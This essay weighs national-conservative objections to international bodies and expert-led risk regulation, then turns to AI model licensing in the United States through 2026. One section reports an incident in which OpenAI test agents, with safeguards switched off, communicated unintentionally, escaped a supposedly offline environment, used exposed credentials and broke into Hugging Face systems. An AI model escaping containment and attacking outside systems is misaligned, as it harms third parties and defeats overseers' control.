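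American conservatives disagreed about joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, on the condition that no sample go to a foreign laboratory. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. Even without that exception, the regime mostly meets the test in the National Conservatism Statement of Principles. Inspectors report what they find, member governments decide what to do about it, and any member can leave on ninety days' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger.

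One clause of the convention goes further. If members can't agree on a change to the lists of chemicals they must declare and open to inspection, two thirds of those voting can make the change, and it binds everyone. In 2019 members agreed by consensus to add the Novichok family of nerve agents, which a would-be assassin had used in England the year before. The Statement's principle counts against the two-thirds clause, but without the clause, one government developing a new poison could keep it off the lists. An inspection treaty for AI would face this problem sooner, because its list of dangerous capabilities would need revising far more often.

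### The European Union

The European Union is the clearest case of what the Statement rejects. On most subjects, fifteen of the twenty-seven member governments can pass a law if their countries hold 65 per cent of the EU's population, and that law overrides conflicting national law. In September 2015 a majority of interior ministers adopted a plan to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers, against the votes of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia.

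Elected governments made that decision, so a Hungarian could not fairly attribute it to unelected experts. Experts have more influence earlier, because in most areas only the unelected European Commission can propose a law. But a Hungarian's main complaint would be that other countries' voters had chosen the ministers who outvoted his. This is the clearest case of Hazony's objection, and more democracy at the European level would make the problem worse by making Hungary easier to outvote.

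Hungary took none of the asylum seekers. The EU's court ruled in 2020 that it had broken the law, and fined it 200 million euros in a later asylum case. The EU put real pressure on Hungary, but an empire in the ordinary sense would have sent troops. Hazony is right that Hungarians did not obey willingly. His claim that only coercion holds such unions together is less convincing, because Hungary has stayed in the EU.

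Comment's critic presses this point, arguing that the EU rests on its members' consent, that other countries are queuing to join, and that Britain's departure proves it had never lost its independence. A national conservative can answer that a right to leave means little if leaving would do a country too much harm. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' bailout terms, and within days their government accepted harsher ones so that Greece could keep the euro. The critic believes the Greeks wanted to stay in the eurozone more than they wanted to refuse the terms. Both accounts fit the facts, and they show that a right to leave protects a country only as far as it can bear the harm of leaving.

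The EU's own safeguard is subsidiarity, but Hazony calls the word a "euphemism for empire". According to a review by CPBML, a small British communist party that also dislikes the EU, he argues that nations under it are independent only as far as the European government decides. National parliaments have rarely managed to make the Commission reconsider a draft, which gives him some support. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he also distrusts the terms "global governance" and "pooled sovereignty".

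### Harms that cross borders

The political scientist Peter Berkowitz, whom Kling quotes in *Yoram Hazony watch*, objects that Hazony says little about the laws and institutions that would hold between independent nations. Nor does Hazony examine when competition among them threatens life on earth. He values that competition, arguing in his 2002 essay that nations copy each other's successes and that rulers govern better when they fear losing their ablest citizens to a neighbour. This is a good argument against uniform AI rules, because if every country had the same rule, nobody could find out whether a looser or a stricter one works better. But it holds only if a failed experiment hurts mainly the country that ran it. A country that lets a company release a model that helps people make pathogens also puts its neighbours at risk.

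National conservatives can reply that states solve such problems by treaty, and cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as a good precedent. Ronald Reagan's government signed it and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. But the protocol also lets a large majority of members speed up the cuts in chemicals already on its list, and the new schedule binds the rest, although members have always made these changes by consensus. Their best precedent therefore departs from the principle of national sovereignty in one narrow, technical respect, which a popular conservative president accepted.

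Hazony's theory sets an upper limit on loyalty, but in Mere Orthodoxy's account, loyalty to mankind might become possible if people faced a threat against which the whole species had to stand together. Some people who warn about AI think it is such a threat. The COVID-19 pandemic is a discouraging precedent, because governments competed for masks and banned vaccine exports.

### Treaties as acts of sovereignty

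In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled that the right to make international agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. On this view, an elected government that joins a strong international body is exercising its sovereignty, and a rule against joining would make the nation less free.

The best reply is that people can use a power in a way that destroys it, as a man would by selling himself into slavery. A promise to destroy particular weapons is very different from a promise to obey whatever a council decides in future. This is the same disagreement as the one about Congress and its agencies, over how much power a legislature may hand over and how easily it can take it back. Some conservatives make a broader objection than this reply supports. The Heritage Foundation's *Burkean Nationalism* complains that elites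 escape accountability through treaties "ratified or not". If even a treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate evades democracy, it is hard to say what a legitimate agreement would look like.

### Weak states and unwilling minorities

The same institution can take more authority from some states than from others. Nine of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council can pass a resolution that binds every country, unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it. The United States can block any resolution it opposes, so its position is close to that of a country deciding whether to join a treaty. Kenya has no veto and can be bound by a resolution it rejects. The Council therefore respects American sovereignty in a way that it does not respect Kenya's.

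Weak states are no freer without international bodies, because stronger states can still limit their choices. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. No international body took part in either decision, and voters in India and Poland, two of the countries the rule would have limited, had no say.

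Hazony accepts that weak nations are not the equals of strong ones. A Catholic critic in The Lamp's *Against the New Nationalism* quotes his view that being a "federated or protectorate state" is the most self-determination that most peoples can attain, and asks how a protectorate differs from an empire. Hazony could answer that international bodies hide the power of strong states without removing it. Burns's *Chosen Nations* reports that he sees the EU as an American protectorate that Germany would dominate if American troops left. That may be so, but it gives a small country no reason to prefer a strong neighbour's protection to a seat and a vote.

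Nations also rule people who never wanted to belong to them. The critic in Comment cites the Scots, whom England absorbed through a deal with their aristocracy, and the Palestinian citizens of Israel. He quotes Hazony, who requires a majority so plainly dominant that "resistance is futile". Hazony has admitted since 2002 that every national state contains minorities who feel less attached to it, but he argues that no alternative has protected them better and that giving each minority its own state would create many weak, unstable states. He also holds that every government must meet a "moral minimum", roughly the Ten Commandments. According to Mere Orthodoxy, he accepts that persecution of a minority may justify outside intervention.

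This reply is reasonable, but it gives up his sharp choice between nations and empires. If a national state may rule reluctant Scots because it does so tolerably well, then unwilling subjects don't by themselves make a government imperial. Whether it is imperial depends on how many there are, how badly it treats them and what they would have instead, and defenders of an international body can ask for it to be judged on the same terms.

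### The popes and a world political authority

Many national conservatives are Catholic, and their position puts them in conflict with their own church. In *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict XVI (2009) wrote of an urgent need for "a true world political authority" with the power to make all parties comply with its decisions. It would manage the global economy, bring about disarmament, protect the environment and regulate migration. Such an authority belongs in the bottom row of the table. Benedict credited the idea to John XXIII, and The Lamp's critic recalls that in 1951 Pius XII praised a movement for world federation as wholly in line with traditional doctrine.

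Like Hazony, Benedict warned of "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature". To avoid it, he wrote, the government of a globalised world must follow subsidiarity, with several layers that work together. Hazony would not accept this assurance, because he thinks subsidiarity disguises such a power.

Benedict also separates world authority from rule by experts, though the two are usually linked. In the same encyclical, he warns against a "technocratic" outlook in which efficiency becomes the only test of truth, and against treating peace as a technical product of agreements between governments. He wants the authority to answer to moral law and to give poorer nations an effective voice.

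Catholic opponents of liberal globalism have answered in different ways. R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things and one of the Statement's drafters, holds that only the Church is a universal community, so no political project should claim a universal mission. The Lamp's critic thinks Reno gives up too much. He argues that empires go wrong when they do not submit to God, and that secular nations go wrong for the same reason. A Catholic who signed the Statement can also say that no existing body meets Benedict's conditions. This is a fair answer to proposals to give the current United Nations power over AI, but it leaves him with no objection in principle to a body that did meet those conditions.

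## The argument that risk regulation enlarges expert power

Benedict XVI wanted a world authority partly because he thought some dangers were too large for any one country. Many American conservatives draw the opposite lesson from large dangers. They think that fear of catastrophe is how experts gain power and why they keep it, at home as much as abroad. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has used a version of this argument against international control of AI. Its target is expert-led risk regulation, meaning rules whose content depends on specialists' estimates of possible harm. It has five premises:

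1. The harm that people fear is uncertain, but it could be enormous.
2. Only specialists can assess it.
3. The law must therefore leave the specialists wide discretion.
4. The danger never ends, so the discretion never ends either.
5. The specialists and their allies treat disagreement as recklessness, so nobody corrects their mistakes.

According to this argument, risk regulation permanently moves power from voters to experts, whatever the people who write the rules intend. Someone can accept the argument and still believe the danger is real. Unlike the complaint that nobody gave a panel of scientists the right to rule, the argument includes a prediction about how officials will behave, so evidence can count for or against it.

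### What the right learned from COVID

Many conservatives see the pandemic as evidence that risk regulation enlarges expert power. *Beyond Safetyism*, published in American Affairs in August 2025, supports some AI regulation but first explains why so many on the right want none. It argues that much of the coalition that elected Trump saw fear and weakness as the left's worst sin in recent years, and lockdowns and masks as a prime example. When President Biden issued an order in 2023 that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, these voters saw the same fear and weakness. Warnings of human extinction reminded them of climate activists and seemed to require "a globalist bureaucracy". Many also remembered COVID, "fairly or not", as a case of the boy who cried wolf.

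The fable of the boy who cried wolf fits COVID-19 poorly, because the disease killed more than a million Americans. Critics have a better case against some of the measures taken to control it. Many American school districts kept children at home for most of the 2020–21 school year, and national mathematics scores fell by more in 2022 than in any earlier round of the test, which began in 1990. Sweden kept its primary schools open and came out of the pandemic with one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe. Officials could not judge the value of a year of schooling from knowledge of the virus alone.

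Roger Bate applies the lesson to AI in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay for the Brownstone Institute, which opponents of lockdowns founded in 2021. Bate used to assume that fears about new technology fade, as the fear that bicycles would make women infertile did. The pandemic changed his view of institutions rather than of technology. He argues that when the stakes look existential, institutions reward decisiveness and certainty and discourage people from admitting mistakes. In debates about AI, he hears the same question, "What if a terrorist builds this?", lead to the same demand that governments act in advance and often in secret. He calls the result an "oversight paradox" because he thinks only governments and international bodies are strong enough to restrain AI, but they are the ones he least trusts to give the power back.

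Bate does not examine any single COVID policy, so the essay is unlikely to persuade readers who remember the pandemic differently. He also trusts companies more than governments because he thinks liability, competition and reputation discipline companies. Yet he reports, and does not answer, the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that competition will make some company cut corners. Liability is also limited, since no court can make a company pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

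### How well the premises hold

*Beyond Safetyism* describes the fears that have dominated public debate, from mass unemployment to rogue superintelligence, as "almost entirely speculative". That was a fair description of the fear of human extinction, but precautions against uncertain harms can still be reasonable, just as it is sensible to insure a house that will probably never burn down. If releasing a model carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing a million people, the expected loss is a hundred lives, which would justify some delay. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is a tenth of a life, and the case for delay nearly disappears. Nobody can measure the probability, so whoever estimates it largely decides the question, and the critics are right that this is a kind of power.

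It is less clear that only specialists can assess the harm. *Beyond Safetyism* points out that they disagree sharply about extinction, so a legislature that relies on them must first choose which ones to believe. The essay does accept part of the premise, saying that the larger risks will take "special expertise to regulate properly", and it leaves them for later. For now it proposes keeping children off chatbots unless a parent consents, because of harms to learning and emotional life that it says people can already see. Legislators can judge that proposal without training in machine learning.

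The premise about discretion doesn't follow from the one about knowledge, because specialists can advise while elected officials decide. An age limit, for example, is a fixed rule that Congress could write itself. But someone still has to decide what the rule covers. The essay would exempt a mathematics program that picks exercises to suit the pupil but not one with a tutor that chats, and it leaves borderline cases to lawmakers and regulators. Almost any rule leaves some discretion, and that discretion grows when the technology changes faster than Congress can amend the law.

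To support the claim that such powers become permanent, the critics can cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in emergencies and never shrink all the way back. COVID is poor evidence for this. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that large employers must have their staff vaccinated or tested, Congress ended the national emergency in April 2023, and many states passed laws that reduced their health officials' powers. Terrorism is a better example. George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and every president since has renewed it. Everyone can see a pandemic fade, but no one can say when the threat of terrorism has ended. Dangerous AI resembles terrorism in this respect, so the critics have good reason to insist on expiry dates for powers to regulate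 it.

In a famous case from the pandemic, officials also treated dissent as recklessness. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which urged governments to protect the old and let everyone else live normally. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, privately called them "fringe" and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down". In 2025 one of the three, Jay Bhattacharya, took Collins's old job. His appointment suggests that elections can correct a scientific establishment, though this one took more than four years to correct. People who doubt the dangers of AI have had an easier time being heard by governments, since one of them, Vice President Vance, made their case at a summit in Paris.

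### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Critics who say that fear of technology leads to a police state often have in mind Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing one by luck, and that it cannot put a ball back.

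Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to build a bomb. A government could hardly ban physics without giving a reason, and the reason would spread the secret. Sooner or later somebody would leak it or rediscover it. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, a few cities would be destroyed, and the police would then confiscate glass, pay informers and raid homes.

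Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

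Bostrom argues that if individuals could destroy cities, only extremely effective preventive policing would stop them. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI reviews the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He thinks this might cost about one per cent of the world's income. If the danger came from states with a reason to strike first, the remedy would be a global authority or a single superpower strong enough to compel them. He writes that a state that refused, out of respect for privacy, to watch its citizens would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

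Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He offers no overall verdict, warns that a world government with a bad ideology might never permit an alternative, and suggests starting with partial measures such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. Critics who treat the paper as a programme leave this out, but they are right to worry about its argument on timing. A recipe for mass destruction could spread within days, while a surveillance system would take years to build, so Bostrom suggests that the system may have to exist before anyone knows it is necessary. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", which he hopes to reduce by requiring several independent bodies to consent to the system's use.

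The paper also gives critics their best support for the claim that expert power would be permanent, because Bostrom holds that the world stays vulnerable for good if nobody ever invents a defence against a black ball. Secrecy makes expert power harder to challenge, since voters cannot check a danger that officials may not describe. The left has also made this complaint. In 1979 the American government tried to stop The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, whom Bostrom quotes in a note, objected to the power of "a few designated 'experts'" to put subjects off limits. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

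In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt matters because Bostrom says the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true.

### Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, responded to Bostrom's paper in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. When the interviewer, Peter Robinson, read him a line from it about the need for effective global governance, Thiel talked about the Antichrist, by which he means a person or system that aims to rule the whole world. In a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who wins the world over, but Thiel objects that Solovyov never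 really explains how. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb explains it. In his view, people since 1945 have been frightened enough to accept a world state, so the Antichrist would come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time".

Thiel then applied this to AI, saying that a government would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anybody anywhere from building a forbidden system. He expected a world government to resemble "East Germany with no escape", with very high taxes, because people could not escape a bad one by moving. Robinson raised Adrian Vermeule's view that a large government can be good if it respects subsidiarity. Thiel answered that once people treat a danger as absolute, all decisions move to the top, and nobody will leave them to a city like Palo Alto.

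Peter Thiel developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He also pointed to existing arrangements such as tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. He thought the United States was the country most likely to hold back a one-world state and also the most likely to become one.

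Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, and *First Things* published an essay by him and Sam Wolfe, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in its August/September issue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, summarises their Antichrist as a kindly technocrat who talks about safety and ethics and builds harmonised rules. In this summary, activists help him without knowing it.

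Some of this rests on a loose reading of the Bible. Thiel takes "peace and safety", a phrase from the first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan, but the letter never uses the word "Antichrist". The political claim doesn't need the verse, but it does depend on fear being a good way to build a world state, and the history of the bomb counts against that. Both superpowers lived with the fear of nuclear annihilation for decades. By Bostrom's account, efforts to disarm had only limited success, and nine states now have the weapons. Bostrom tells this story to show that the world might fail to act in time, but it is also a reason to doubt that talk of Armageddon brings anyone to world power. *Beyond Safetyism* suggests why. It observes that the public struggles to attend to abstract threats and that shrill warnings tend to push people towards deregulation.

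Thiel could reply that fear helps governments seize power once a disaster has happened. The day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, Hitler's government obtained a decree suspending civil liberties that remained in force until 1945. This is a precedent for permanent emergency rule. But Hitler was exploiting fear of a Communist uprising and already had a private army, and it is hard to find a case in which a safety regulator became a dictatorship.

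Thiel's reason for fearing the one-world state more than Armageddon is also weak. He told Robinson that "no one's worried about it". Neglect may be a reason to think harder about a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. His claim also isn't quite true, since Yoram Hazony and the national conservatives worry about it a great deal, and Bostrom lists the same danger in his paper.

### Fear of tyranny as a speculative fear

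An inescapable world state is also an uncertain and enormous harm, as Thiel seems to accept. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic piece by his fellow Palantir founder Joe Lonsdale, quotes him telling the columnist Ross Douthat that "one-world governance" is people's default answer to every existential risk. According to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel proposed in the same interview that the one-world state be added to the list of such risks, as "another type of a bad singularity". Anyone who dismisses the fear of rogue AI because it has never happened should therefore dismiss the fear of an inescapable world state too.

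The two cases differ on discretion. Thiel wants no agency to guard against the Antichrist, and he refused to give his audience a "systematic formula" for resisting him. But if the state doesn't decide how to test a dangerous model, the company that built it does, and Thiel has money in the industry. Lichtenberg finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist looks like everyone who might constrain Thiel's investments. A self-interested argument can still be sound, so Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith if regulators are the legionnaires of the Antichrist. Critics of Collins accused him of similarly preventing good-faith debate with the Great Barrington scientists.

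One way to choose between two speculative dangers is to ask which mistakes people could undo. Thiel's warning has real force against a worldwide Panopticon, which might be impossible to remove. It has much less force against a national office that tests models, because Congress can close the office, but a company that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot get it back.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

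Less than a year after *Beyond Safetyism* called the main fears about AI speculative, AI agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their work. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company spotted the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the attacker had done. It didn't know whose model was responsible.

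The model belonged to OpenAI, as did a second one that took part. OpenAI said in an August technical report that it was testing the hacking skills of an internal research prototype and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could really do, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents began communicating with one another, which nobody had intended. On 8 July they reached the internet. They found login credentials that other people had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI concludes that they were trying to solve the test they had been given.

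OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got out and three days after Hugging Face went public. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. There had been earlier signs, including an alert on 27 June that led staff to one of the tests, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act.

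AI agents have now escaped a company's controls and broken into somebody else's computers. The incident was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and agents that cheat on a test are not trying to take over the world. Someone who thought in June that extinction from AI was very unlikely had some reason to raise that estimate in August, but the incident didn't show by how much.

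A voter needs no expertise to conclude that a company's experiments should not break into other people's systems, or that the company should have to tell the victims quickly. But finding out how the breach happened required OpenAI's own records, and outsiders know most of it because OpenAI chose to publish. The breach gives mixed support to Bate's trust in private feedback. Hugging Face had its own reasons to watch its systems and caught the attack, and OpenAI disclosed its part soon after discovering it. But OpenAI's fear for its reputation had not led it to notice its part in time.

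Opponents of regulation can also cite the case. The agents escaped during a test of how dangerous they were, with safeguards switched off for that purpose. A law that required more such tests without stricter containment rules for companies could cause more breaches like this one.

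## Licensing of advanced AI models

No American law required OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to get permission before it ran the test in which its agents escaped. A licensing law could give a regulator the power to refuse permission for such tests.

### Who would hold the power

Burnham identified a ruling class by its control over access to production and its favoured share of what is produced. If Congress created a board that had to approve every advanced model before release, the board would control access in one important way, since a company that spent a billion dollars training a model could earn nothing from it until the board approved it. But the company would still decide whom to hire, what to build and what to charge, and Burnham thought the power to hire and fire was central to control. In his terms, licensing would transfer part of the company's ownership to the board, but probably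 not most of it.

It is harder to say who gets the favoured share. Board members would earn much less than the engineers whose work they judge, though some might later take well-paid jobs at companies they had licensed. Companies that already hold licences could gain more if the board keeps competitors out.

Two theories that conservatives often use together conflict on licensing. Burnham expected rewards to go to whoever has control, so officials who license an industry should gradually take it over. Critics who fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it should control, expect the industry to take over the officials. An agency can't both control an industry and serve it in the same decision. One way to tell which is happening is to see whether the agency or the industry gives way when they disagree, and in 2026 each gave way once.

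Voters also need a way to remove whoever decides. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time, but hardly anyone can dismiss a staff scientist for an unwelcome test result. If the secretary signs whatever the staff send up, the staff hold the power, even if the statute gives it to the secretary. Burnham complained in 1959 that cabinet secretaries were fronts for their permanent officials.

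### How a licence could protect the companies that ask for it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics of AI licensing apply his argument to AI companies. They say tests, lawyers and months of waiting would cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and so burden the small one more. A licensing board would also have to learn to recognise a dangerous model, and many of the people who know how work for the largest companies, so the board would be likely to copy those companies' methods into its rules. Newcomers who work differently would then struggle to qualify. Critics say the leading companies can foresee this, which is why they ask for licences in the name of safety.

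The critics' best precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which chose the airlines that could fly between American states until Alfred Kahn and Congress dismantled the system. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the main domestic airline business, and it granted none. Most of the large airlines opposed Congress's effort to end the system.

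Drug regulation is a counterexample. The Food and Drug Administration requires trials that take years and often cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet small firms originate more than half of the new drugs it approves. This is partly because the airline board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, which let existing airlines argue that it didn't. The drug agency decides whether a medicine is safe and effective, regardless of how many rivals are on sale. An AI law that had regulators judge only the model would therefore be harder for existing companies to capture than one that had them judge whether the market needs it.

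Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require a guaranteed way of shutting down advanced AI systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers. Unless Congress makes an exception, such a rule could remove free competitors from the market, even if nobody intended that.

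The capture argument would be stronger if licensed companies lobbied to extend the requirement to smaller rivals, got faster approvals than newcomers with similar models, or fought repeal as the airlines did. It would be weaker if the leading companies bore most of the cost, lobbied against the licence and still faced new competitors. Companies may support a licence because they profit from it, but that motive alone doesn't show whether the licence is justified. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because closed bars sent them customers.

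### Altman's agency and the 2023 framework

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known call for licensing on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects below the threshold. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman was qualified to run the agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

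An industry leader who offers to suggest his own regulators is close to what Stigler described. Marc Andreessen made this accusation the next month in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", using Yandle's terms. The bootleggers, he wrote, were chief executives who wanted a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He cited the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which left the largest banks larger than before. Andreessen also had a commercial interest, since his firm invests in start-ups. Microsoft's May 2023 proposal to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them supported his argument, because few companies were better placed to operate a licensed data centre.

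Other critics thought licensing would fail even without regulatory capture, and their objections did not depend on distrust of experts. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that training costs fall too fast for licensing to stop anyone from getting dangerous models, and that concentrating AI in a few companies would create risks of its own.

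Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised the capture argument at Altman's hearing in May 2023. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Yet in September he and the Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a framework that began with a licensing regime. An independent oversight body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models and of models used for high-risk purposes such as face recognition. It could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework also included the right to sue that Hawley had wanted, so he seems to have tried to address his worry about capture in its design.

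Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst at the R Street Institute, called the framework an escalation in a "war on computation". He had reason to object to its scope, since it could cover a small firm that sells face-recognition software and is far from the frontier of AI. But someone who opposes rule by experts would object mainly to the agency's independence. If the president cannot easily dismiss the agency, companies have more difficulty influencing it through the president, but it is also less accountable to voters. Making the agency more independent therefore addresses the objection that companies will control it but strengthens the objection that nobody will.

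OpenAI's later conduct counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, that licensing mainly protects the leading companies. While Altman was asking Congress to require licences in 2023, his company was lobbying the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category in the EU's AI law. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. If the argument were right, OpenAI should have wanted licensing more in 2025, when it had more business to protect. A critic can answer that Altman wanted licensing only on his own terms, or that he no longer needed it. Either answer is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the prediction that incumbents will keep asking for licensing.

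### From the Energy Department bill to the cancelled order

Republican interest in licensing continued after the 2023 framework. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney led a bipartisan group behind the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers whose systems cross a threshold of computing power to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before selling them.

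The choice of department makes some sense, because the Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and already employs people who handle classified risks. The bill would fine a company at least a million dollars a day for breaking the rule. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which meets the demand for expiry dates on emergency powers. But the bill would also require the department to develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, including nationalisation. Burnham had predicted that the state would take over the major industries, and a populist Republican was now asking officials to plan for that in one of them. A year later the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

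In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of AI models before release. An analyst at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, said such approval would be a "giant step backwards for innovation". TheZvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, which reprints the comment, corrects the report's claim that Britain had such a system. British officials test models before release, but companies cooperate voluntarily.

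More than 60 Trump allies called for mandatory testing and approval of AI models, a stricter rule than the White House was preparing. Its draft order only invited companies to show the government their models before release. On 21 May Trump called off the order, saying he did not want to do anything that could weaken America's lead in AI.

According to the legal site Lawfare, the White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the signing but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from the investor David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. They publicly complained that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, and they also worried that a voluntary review might turn into a licensing system. If their calls caused the cancellation, this is good evidence that the industry can influence the government.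 But they used their influence to stop a review that might have led to licensing, which is the opposite of what the capture argument predicts.

The allies' request also left open who would approve the models. The essayist in The American Conservative, who distrusts both regulators and technology companies, asked for auditing wherever AI is used to exercise public power but did not say who would decide on a particular model. Anyone who shares that distrust but wants an approval rule has to say who would decide, and can hardly avoid relying on some body of officials that employs specialists.

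### A licensing system without a licensing law

Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a revised order. It cut the government's window for examining a model before release from 90 days to at most 30, and it gave the work to the national security establishment instead of the civilian office that had been testing models. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and stated that it created no licence. According to Just Security, a site on national security law, the president had to make it voluntary because a permit system needs a basis in statute and courts would quickly block one without it.

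Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, using a statute that Congress had written for another purpose. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because a company that serves customers over the internet cannot easily tell which of them are foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July.

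Lee (2026) notes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that at first nobody outside the government could tell whether Anthropic was a special case. This became clear within two weeks, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request. The White House's science policy and cybersecurity offices took part in the decision, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI said that this sort of vetting should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, news came on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

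On the same day, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the internet from inside their test. The government had been deciding whether the public could use the model, but the accident happened inside the company, so a licence that covers only release would not have prevented it.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. By October the administration had not published the framework that the June order called for. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating companies could still share models with other governments. Axios had already called the approach a "shadow AI policy", made by intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

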